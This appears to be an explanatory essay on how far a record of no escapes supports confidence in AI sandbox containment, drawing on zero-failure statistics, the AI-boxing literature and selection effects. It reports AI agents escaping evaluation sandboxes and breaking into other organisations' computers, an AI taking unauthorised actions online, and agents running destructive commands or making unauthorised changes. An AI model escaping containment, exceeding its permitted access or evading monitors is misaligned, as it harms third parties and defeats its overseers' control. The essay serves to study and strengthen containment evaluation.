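# What a record of no escapes shows about AI containment

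## What an escape is and what must happen before one is recorded

AI containment is the use of technical limits on what an AI agent can read, change or reach. Older papers call it confinement or boxing. People who run agents behind such limits, sometimes many thousands of times, may argue that the containment works because no agent has got out. Such a record can be good evidence, but only if the agents sometimes tried something the limits had to block and someone was checking for escapes.

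An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. Given a task, the agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a program, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of such systems and notes that many deployments let agents read files, run commands and call outside tools with little or no human approval of each step.

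A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent runs. It is usually a container, which walls off a group of programs on a shared machine, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole separate computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies heavily on sandboxes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains that they let evaluators observe a model's behavior and capabilities without real-world harm.

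Some tests rely almost entirely on the sandbox. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measures how well a model can attack computer systems, it switches off the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, to find out what the underlying model can do. Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

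In deployment, users routinely have to choose between giving an agent free access to their files and constantly approving its actions, according to a review Rashidi cites of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks. A sandbox avoids this choice by letting the agent work unattended while limiting the damage it can do. It also doesn't depend on the model's good intentions. Rashidi points out that a model with good aims can still take a dangerous action if the surrounding system allows it, and that an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if that system blocks the action.

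### Breakouts and open paths

An escape is any case in which an agent acts on systems that its containment was meant to keep out of reach. Borderline cases therefore depend on what the containment was for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an AISI test in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so reaching the internet was not an escape. The model's actions there would count as an escape only if a technical limit was supposed to keep it away from the systems it acted on. If the testers only expected it to leave those systems alone, it misbehaved but did not escape.

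There are two kinds of escape. In a breakout, the agent defeats a barrier that was in place. In an open-path crossing, the agent leaves by a route that someone left open by mistake, without defeating a barrier. Both kinds occurred in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation in what OpenAI called "a highly isolated environment", its models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Claude models reached the internet through a connection that nobody running the test knew was live. Those models then broke into other organisations' computers, but the barriers they defeated there were not part of the containment.

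In a breakout, an agent of a certain ability gets past a barrier that was in place, which is direct evidence about the barrier's strength. An open-path crossing gives almost no such evidence, because the agent never met a barrier. It shows that the operators believed in a barrier that wasn't there. It also undermines any earlier record of no escapes from the same set-up. If the route was open during those earlier runs too, they never tested the barrier, however many there were.

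The two kinds are hard to tell apart when somebody has configured a barrier badly. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, a collection of deliberately weakened sandboxes, counts getting through such a barrier as a breakout. That seems right, since the agent still has to recognise the weakness and exploit it. But a breakout from a badly configured container is weak evidence that an agent could escape a well configured one, so it helps to know how each barrier was configured at the time.

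### Four conditions

Developers count their experience in runs. A run, as Fortune (2026) explains the term, is a single test session in which a model gets a task inside a controlled environment while its actions go into a log. The stored log of the model's reasoning, actions and results is the transcript. A clean record is a set of runs in which nobody has recorded an escape, and the word "recorded" matters, because an escape has to pass through four stages before it can spoil one:

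1. A way out exists. It may be a flaw in the barrier or a route that someone left open.
2. The agent attempts to act beyond its boundary.
3. The attempt succeeds.
4. Someone notices, and writes it down as an escape.

An agent attempts an escape when it tries to act on systems outside the boundary, whatever its motive. Anthropic reports that Claude did not "deliberately attempt to escape its test environment" in any of its three incidents. The models had been told they had no internet access, and for much of the time they thought the real computers they found were part of the exercise. These runs still count as attempts. A record of only deliberate attempts would leave them out, even though a mistaken agent can do the same damage as one that means to escape.

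The expected number of recorded escapes is the product of the number of runs, the share of runs in which a way out existed, the share of those in which the agent made an attempt, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of successes that someone noticed. Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs, all with some way out. The agent makes an attempt in one run in a hundred, which gives 100 attempts. One attempt in ten succeeds, which gives 10 escapes, and someone notices one escape in ten. The developer should expect one recorded escape, and could easily have none by chance even though ten occurred.

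If any share is zero, the product is zero. The table gives four invented histories of 10,000 runs each, all with no recorded escapes.

| What kept the record clean | Runs with a way out | Attempts | Escapes | Recorded escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier has no way through | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent never tries | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent tries but lacks the skill | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
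| Nobody notices | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the last column can't tell the sound barrier from the other three cases, and so can't conclude from "none has got out" that the containment works. Counting attempts as well would help a good deal, because it would expose the agent that never tries. It would not separate the sound barrier from the unskilled agent, since both show 100 attempts and no escape. That difference appears only when a more capable model arrives, and the developer needs to know before then.

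The four conditions also depend on different things. Whether a way out exists depends on the barrier and how people set it up. Whether the agent makes an attempt depends on the model, the task and the instructions. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on the agent's skill and how hard that particular way out is to use. Whether anyone notices depends on logs, alarms and people with the time to read them. Only the existence of a way out is purely a matter of the containment, but success also depends partly on it, because a barrier with a hole still gives some protection if it is hard to get through.

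The shares multiplied in sequence may still depend on one another. For example, an agent may try more often when a way out is easy to see. The skill that lets an agent get out may also help it avoid notice, in which case the unrecorded escapes would tend to be the most serious ones.

An escape can also go unnoticed when the agent is not cunning. In the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its own search of the logs had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. That incident dated from January and came to light in August, so the record of those runs showed no escape in the months between.

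### From confined programs to boxed AI

Computer scientists described the problem of unnoticed escapes half a century ago, in ordinary programs rather than AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who must give private data to someone else's program in order to use it. The program could do its job badly, which would leave wrong answers as evidence. It could also pass the data to its owner, which Lampson observed would generally leave no sign. He called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

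Lampson's first rule for confining a program was total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. The rule would be enough, but he dismissed it as impractical because it rules out even innocuous requests to the operating system, since these can carry information out. His fallback was to let a confined program call others if they were also confined or were trusted not to leak. The designers of the trusted part, usually the core of the operating system, must then list every channel through which information could leave and block each one. Lampson sorted the channels into three classes: storage that another program can later read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are side effects that nobody intended to carry information.

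Lampson thought the job was possible in principle, but it depends on a complete list of channels, and he wrote that "There is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". In terms of the four conditions, he had found that people cannot easily establish that no way out exists and cannot count on noticing when a program has used one. For customers willing to tolerate some leakage, he suggested the easier course of limiting how much a covert channel could carry. This was an early example of asking how much information gets out instead of whether any does.

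The writers who applied Lampson's idea to AI worried about a system that would act, not just leak information as his program could. Eric Drexler had suggested in 1986 that people might confine superhuman machines and study their outputs in safety. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, staged a challenge to this proposal. One person played an AI in sealed hardware with a text channel as its only outlet, another played the gatekeeper, and they talked for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't let the AI out, the AI player paid $10 in the first test and $20 in the second. Yudkowsky argued that a strong box doesn't help if its human keeper can be talked into opening it. The suggested rules kept everything secret except the outcome, and Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence."

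In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the strictest form of the box, a leakproof system, which is a simulated world from which no information reaches ours. He called such a system "impossible, or at least pointless", as quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It would be pointless because nobody can learn anything from a box that lets nothing out. Yampolskiy (2011) replied in *Leakproofing the singularity* with a formal definition of the AI confinement problem and a protocol for a more secure box. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm from superintelligent AI while people drew some benefit.

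Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) then returned to ordinary computer security in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They regarded containment as a tool for testing AI systems, not as a long-term answer to the dangers of AI. They checked a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more would follow. A sandbox with no recorded escapes from that period therefore probably had a way out that nobody had yet found.

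They also explained that disconnecting a machine from the internet is not enough, because it does not protect the monitoring systems or the integrity of the tests. An agent that can tamper with those can affect what goes into the record. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), had raised a related difficulty. Testing whether a system at least as intelligent as a person is safe may itself be unsafe, so developers want to contain the system during testing, but they need tests before they can trust the containment.

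Most of these authors assumed that an AI would try to escape. Babcock and colleagues started from the theory that an advanced AI with almost any goal will come to seek resources and its own survival, and so will have reasons to get out. They added that even if the theory is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard the problem is. The assumption is cautious when designing a barrier, but it can make a clean record look like stronger evidence than it is. Ten thousand runs without an escape would be impressive if every agent was trying hard to get out, but they establish very little if hardly any of them tried.

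### Which evidence bears on which condition

Evidence about containment comes in several kinds, and most bear on only some of the four conditions. The statistics of zero failures put an upper limit on the rate of recorded escapes, but that rate is the product of all four conditions, so the limit doesn't show how much each one contributes. Reports of actual escapes describe runs in which all four were met, though sometimes people noticed the escape only months later. Reviews of old logs bear mainly on noticing, since they turn up what people missed the first time. In an ability test, the experimenters tell a model to get out, which supplies the attempt and lets them measure whether a way out exists and whether the model can use it. In a willingness test, they leave out the instruction and observe whether the model tries anyway. Formal proofs address the first condition directly, by trying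 to show that no way out of a specified kind exists. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, can draw on any of this evidence, and its author has to say which of the four conditions is supposed to fail and why it will keep failing.

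## What zero failures in many similar trials can prove

Suppose a developer runs an agent n times in a sandbox and records no escapes. The record is easiest to interpret if every run has the same chance of an escape, no run affects another, and the developer sees every escape. Real runs are rarely so uniform, and people miss escapes, so conclusions from this ideal case usually overstate safety. The calculation is still useful because if a safety claim fails even when every assumption favours it, the people making it are clearly overoptimistic. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, defends this kind of calculation.

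### The exact bound and the rule of three

If each run independently has a chance p of an escape, the chance of no escapes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For 100 runs, that chance is 37% if p is 1% and 0.6% if p is 5%. A record of 100 runs without an escape therefore makes a 5% escape rate hard to believe but leaves a 1% rate quite plausible.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had exactly a 5% chance. To find it, set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solve for p, which gives

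p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this simpler formula, the rule of three, to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths or complications. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients, since the approximation is poor for very small n.

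| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95%, or 1 in 34 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995%, or 1 in 3,339 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996%, or 1 in 333,800 | 0.0003% |

The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. A perfect barrier and one that lets an agent out once every ten million runs would both very probably go 10,000 runs without an escape, and the bound would be the same for each. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make such effects look more frequent than they are. The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

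A small upper bound on the escape rate can still allow many escapes if the agent runs often enough. After 10,000 clean runs, the data don't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000. Over a million deployed runs, that rate would produce about 300 escapes.

A process that sometimes fails can easily produce a long run without failures. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, made a software tool fail at random, at rates chosen in advance, to see how three small language models would explain the failures. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, no failures occurred in the experiment. Mao knew the rates were not zero and attributed the result to too few trials, but a developer with a record of no escapes doesn't know the true escape rate.

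### How prior knowledge changes the answer

The bound uses only the number of runs. A developer usually knows something else, such as how similar sandboxes have fared, and can include it by using Bayesian statistics. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible escape rates that represents what they believed before the runs. They then use the results to update the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior.

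For trials that either fail or don't, statisticians often use a beta distribution as the prior, with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* clean trials, *a* stays the same and *b* grows by *n*. If *a* and *b* both equal 1, all failure rates are equally likely at the start, and the posterior puts 95% of its probability below about 3/(*n* + 1), which is almost exactly the rule of three.

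An informative prior can give a very different answer. Winkler and colleagues use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might reasonably expect the new one to be similar. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%, which is equivalent to having seen 0.042 serious reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients with no serious reactions are added, there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Most of that difference comes from what the doctor believed about the new agent beforehand.

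Several priors could reasonably be called neutral about the failure rate, but they lead to different conclusions when there are zero failures. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten clean trials the 95% point can be anywhere from nearly zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks. Some of them concentrate probability near 0% and near 100%. A few clean trials then rule out the rates near 100% and leave the analyst almost certain that the rate is tiny, though the data hardly justify that certainty.

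So a developer who wants to rely on a prior has to defend it with evidence. Babcock and colleagues found recent critical vulnerabilities on record for every major sandbox product they checked, which is a reason to doubt any prior that makes a flaw very unlikely.

Using the upper bound as a cautious substitute for a prior can also lead people to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Using that bound, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using a prior based on medical experts' advice. Overstating the false-positive rate made her result look less worrying than it was. A developer could make the same mistake with an escape alarm that has never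 gone off falsely, because assuming the highest false-alarm rate that fits the record would make the first real alarm easier to dismiss.

### Failure rates too low to test

When the acceptable failure rate is very low, the rule of three requires a very large number of trials without a failure. Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, since a common requirement in their field is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation.

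*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. For the system to have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

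A stronger prior could shorten the testing, but Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and is willing to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. They also asked whether a good track record could justify such a belief. Suppose n earlier products from the same development method all met the requirement. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the chance that the next product will meet it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Combining a good track record with a long failure-free test helps, but in their view not dramatically.

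In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

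Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second. It probably doesn't help much with AI agents either. Developers can run many copies at once, but a realistic test of an agent takes about as long as the task itself.

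The best-known version of this calculation is for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate, and a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Since real cars would probably have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test the injury rate.

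In the exchange that Chambers reproduces, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before large numbers are allowed on the roads, whereas Jones's calculation assumes they are already there.

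I think Jones's objection is stronger for AI agents than for cars, because developers can accumulate runs very quickly. At a million runs a day, three days without an escape lower the bound on the escape rate to one in a million. But Strigini's answer applies too, since most of those runs would be in deployment, where an escape does real damage. The more runs a developer plans, the lower the escape rate has to be. To be 95% confident that the expected number of escapes in the next N runs is below one, a developer needs about 3N clean runs. For a year at a million runs a day, that means about three years of clean runs at the same pace.

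### How far a clean result should change belief

To judge how much a clean record should change their mind, a developer needs a likelihood ratio rather than an upper bound. The ratio is how many times more probable the record is under one hypothesis than under another. Kaur (2026) works it out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests in which researchers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful answers.

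Kaur compares an elevated failure rate, p₁, with an acceptable one, p₀, which in most of the examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio further below 1 favours the acceptable rate more strongly. For example, AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. The chance of seeing no failures on it is 59% if the failure rate is 0.001 and 77% if the rate is 0.0005, so the ratio is 0.77. For someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely, 520 tests without a failure would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

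The same benchmark does much better when failures are common. Kaur calls it false certification when a model with an unacceptable failure rate produces a clean result by luck. At a true failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of this below 5%. This is the same calculation as for the exact bound, but it fixes the rate and solves for the number of trials. The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean trials needed at different rates. The rows about odds compare each rate with half that rate.

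| Goal | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The relevant row depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's decision rule requires the hundredfold cut in the odds. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, zero failures can't halve the odds once the failure rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for failures this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and find another kind of evidence.

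Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and an acceptable failure rate half the elevated one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750. At lower rates, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and at 1 in 10,000 it provides about 26 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. At higher rates, the clean result is stronger evidence. For example, at a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and at half that rate between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favours the lower rate, but less strongly than no failures would.

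The crossing point falls as the number of trials grows. With 10,000 trials, it would be about 1 in 14,400.

Adding trials is often a slow way to get better evidence. Kaur shows that the strength of the evidence depends on how differently a test turns out for safe and unsafe systems. If an expert attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark with an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. If the attack succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To find out how often an attack works on unsafe systems, testers need a positive control, which is a system they know to be unsafe. Measuring how often it works on acceptable systems is even harder.

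Testers must also be careful what they count as a trial. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has carried out one trial by Kaur's definition. Starting from scratch with a different expert would count as a second trial.

### From harmful answers to escapes

Kaur's results concern harmful answers, but the formulas apply to any event, including an escape, that either happens or doesn't in each of a series of independent trials. However, a 1% rate of harmful answers gives no reason to expect a 1% rate of escapes. Ordinary agent runs also differ from benchmark prompts. Every prompt in AdvBench asks for something harmful, whereas many agent runs may involve no attempt to escape. The grader also sees the harmful answer directly, but may not see an escape.

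The strength of the evidence also depends on which hypotheses are compared. A developer may want to compare a flawed barrier with one that has no way through, rather than one that fails half as often. The acceptable rate is then zero, and the likelihood ratio of a clean record becomes (1 − p₁)^n. For 520 runs and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.59, which is somewhat stronger evidence than Kaur's 0.77. But a single breakout would now refute the favourable hypothesis, so there is no crossing point above which a clean record counts for more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a similar asymmetry in capability tests, where one success shows that a system can do at least that much, but failures don't show what it can't do.

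Kaur's point about discrimination may be the most useful one for containment. A positive control here would be a sandbox with a known weakness. If an agent nearly always escapes from the control but repeatedly fails to escape from the sandbox being tested, a handful of trials can be stronger evidence than thousands of ordinary runs. The strength of this evidence depends on the control, because an agent that can find a known weakness may still miss a different one.

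### Claims that a capability is absent

Developers sometimes also claim that the agent itself lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this claim as a statistical test. The evaluator names a threshold, runs n independent trials, counts the successes, and asks whether the results justify concluding that the true success rate is below the threshold. When they applied the method to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered, meaning the evaluations had too little chance of showing that the success rate was below the threshold implied by the accompanying policy claims.

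In a hypothetical evaluation, a model makes 50 attempts to escape a sandbox, and all of them fail. The exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%. If the policy requires a success rate below 1%, this evaluation could never have shown that the model meets it, because 50 failures out of 50 was the best possible result. The evaluator needed at least 299 attempts, all of them failures.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use sequential testing to reduce the number of trials. The evaluator checks the accumulated evidence as trials come in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. That is a worthwhile reduction for 300 trials, but if the threshold requires 3 million, the evaluator may still need 1.8 million.

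Testing several capabilities raises the number of clean trials needed still further, because each test is another chance to wrongly conclude, by luck, that a dangerous capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt one remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, the permitted error rate for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%, and each test needs 528 clean trials instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%.

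The effect of a stricter statistical standard depends on what a test assumes at the outset. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the capability is present, so a stricter standard makes it harder to declare a model safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns how far AI helps people to cause harm, discusses the kind of study that starts by assuming that the AI makes no difference and looks for evidence that it does. A stricter standard in such a study makes a danger easier to miss, so the paper's warning that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks is compatible with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's recommendation.

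For the same reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises researchers who find no significant effect to test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, rather than report "no significant difference." A developer can do the same for containment by setting the highest acceptable escape rate before the runs begin and claiming success only if the upper bound falls below it.

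## Selection effects: runs without motive, ability or detection

A developer can easily get a low upper bound on the escape rate from runs that could never have produced an escape. An agent that corrects the spelling in one file adds a run to the total but doesn't test the sandbox. A developer may know exactly how many runs took place but have little idea how many included an escape attempt.

The same difficulty comes up with self-driving cars, because a car that drives more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a crash count is not an estimate of risk until someone defines the exposure behind it, such as miles driven on a certain type of road. The equivalent exposure for a barrier is the number of attempts to get past it.

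### A million runs and a hundred attempts

Suppose a developer has a million clean runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is 3 per million runs. Now suppose that only 1 run in 10,000 contained a real attempt to act beyond the boundary. The million runs then contain 100 attempts, and the upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 3%.

The two bounds are consistent, since 3% of 1 in 10,000 is 3 in a million. "At most 3 in a million" suggests an excellent barrier, but the record doesn't rule out a poor one that lets through one attempt in 33.

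The record limits only the chance that an attempt succeeds and someone notices it. If people would notice half of all successful attempts, that chance is half the success rate, so the bound on the success rate doubles to about 6%. With *m* attempts and a detection probability of *d*, the bound is roughly 3/(*m* × *d*), as long as *m* isn't very small. The table gives more exact figures.

| Attempts in a million clean runs | All escapes noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
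|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | no bound |
| 0 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

"No bound" means that the record would have had more than a 5% chance of being clean even if every attempt had succeeded. With 100 attempts, this is the case when the detection probability is below about 3%. If there were no attempts, the record is no evidence about the barrier, however good the detection.

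All this assumes that the developer knows how many attempts there were. Counting them means searching the logs for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and a failed attempt may go unnoticed because it did no damage. Attempts can far outnumber successes. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.1, attempted violations in 82% of cases, but successful violations occurred in only 41% of cases. The two figures come from different versions of the test environment, so they are only a rough guide to how many attempts a count of successes would miss.

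### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist, a scientist who studies fish, examining his catch. In the passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*, the scientist concludes that "No sea-creature is less than two inches long." If small creatures slip through the mesh, this would be true of the catch whatever lived in the sea. When an onlooker points this out, the ichthyologist replies that anything his net can't catch is outside the scope of his science. A developer who counts only the escapes that alarms detected is making a similar mistake.

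The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the example in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), using likelihood ratios. Suppose one hypothesis is that the sea has no small fish and the other is that half its fish are small. With a fine net, a large catch without any small fish would be nearly impossible under the second hypothesis, so it would strongly favour the first. A coarse net would catch no small fish under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the catch is not evidence for either. Sober calls this an observation selection effect. To calculate an observation's probability, one has to account for how the observer came to make it.

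If finding something would support a hypothesis, then looking for it and not finding it must count against the hypothesis, at least slightly. So the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. Sober suggests reading it charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence.

A record of no escapes counts in favour of the containment or not at all. A sceptic can question how much it counts, but can't treat it as a sign that agents are secretly waiting to escape. Earl Warren made this kind of mistake in 1942, when he was attorney general of California. He argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous, because it suggested that an organised group was biding its time. Yudkowsky answers, in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, that such a group might delay, but an absence of sabotage is still more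 likely if there is no group.

A developer can ask whether the record would have looked different if the barrier had been weak. Suppose a weak barrier lets through one attempt in ten. If there were 100 attempts and people would notice every escape, it would produce a clean record about 0.003% of the time, so a clean record is excellent evidence that the barrier is not that weak. If people would notice only half the escapes, the chance of a clean record rises to 0.6%, so the record is still good evidence. With a single attempt and perfect detection the chance is 90%, and with no attempts it is 100%, the same as for a perfect barrier.

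### Agents with no reason to leave

If an agent can finish its task inside the sandbox, it usually has no reason to try anything else, but a small change in the task's surroundings can give it one. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. The agents could reach every app, but the user's request authorised changes in only some of them. Crossing this boundary was not an escape, because the boundary was an instruction rather than a technical limit. Agents tried to make changes in an unauthorised app in 0.5% of runs with the ordinary tasks, and in 24.5% when Lia and Dipta added text that called for such a change.

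If a barrier had blocked access to the unauthorised apps, 10,000 ordinary runs would have tested it about 50 times, and 10,000 runs with the added text about 2,450 times. So two developers with equally long clean records could have very different amounts of evidence about their barriers, depending on what their agents happened to read.

Even a test with a designated attacker can end up without an attack. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) had language models decide when to interfere with a pair of simulated robots, while a statistical test judged whether the robots' rate of dangerously close approaches was below a set limit. One of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, refused the role at all five decision points, so nobody attacked the robots, and the test certified them after three episodes. In another trial, a software fault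 left the attacker idle for 36 of 40 episodes, and the test again certified the robots. Singh reports both as results about an idle attacker, but a summary that mentioned only the certificates would have made them look like successful defences.

Testers may also give an agent only one kind of reason to misbehave. Many security tests plant an attacker's instruction somewhere the agent will read it, as the well-known InjecAgent test does in all 1,054 of its basic cases. But *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, contains 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered, including destructive commands and publications that nobody had asked for. A perfect score on InjecAgent would be no evidence about failures like these.

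### Agents too weak to get out

An agent may also do no harm because it isn't capable of much. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (*Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, 2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap mattered for safety, such as when a payment page appears though the user only asked for a song. The agent could act safely (for example, by asking the user first), act unsafely (by paying), or do neither (by tapping the wrong part of the screen).

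The strongest agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the safe action in 62% of cases and the unsafe action in 10.4%. The weakest, AutoGLM 9B, took the safe action in 19% and the unsafe action in 9.5%, and did nothing useful in the other 71.5%. When it did act relevantly, AutoGLM made the wrong choice a third of the time, compared with a seventh for Gemini. Counting only harmful outcomes would make the two agents look about equally safe.

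Tang and colleagues call this sort of harmlessness brittle, because it may disappear as soon as the model gets better at using the phone. They also found that ability alone doesn't determine how often an agent does harm. GELab-Zero 4B, the second weakest agent on ordinary phone tasks, took the unsafe action 41.5% of the time, more than any other agent. So a developer can't assume that weak agents are harmless or that a stronger one will be worse, and has to measure ability and choice separately.

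A developer whose models differ in ability should therefore count attempts separately for each model. If 90 of the 100 attempts in the worked example came from models that could hardly use a command line, only 10 were serious, and the bound for a capable agent is 26% instead of 3%.

### Runs with no opportunity

Some runs can't fail because the relevant situation never arises. An agent that never tries to use the internet doesn't test a rule that blocks internet access, even if the agent is highly capable and would have been willing to break the rule.

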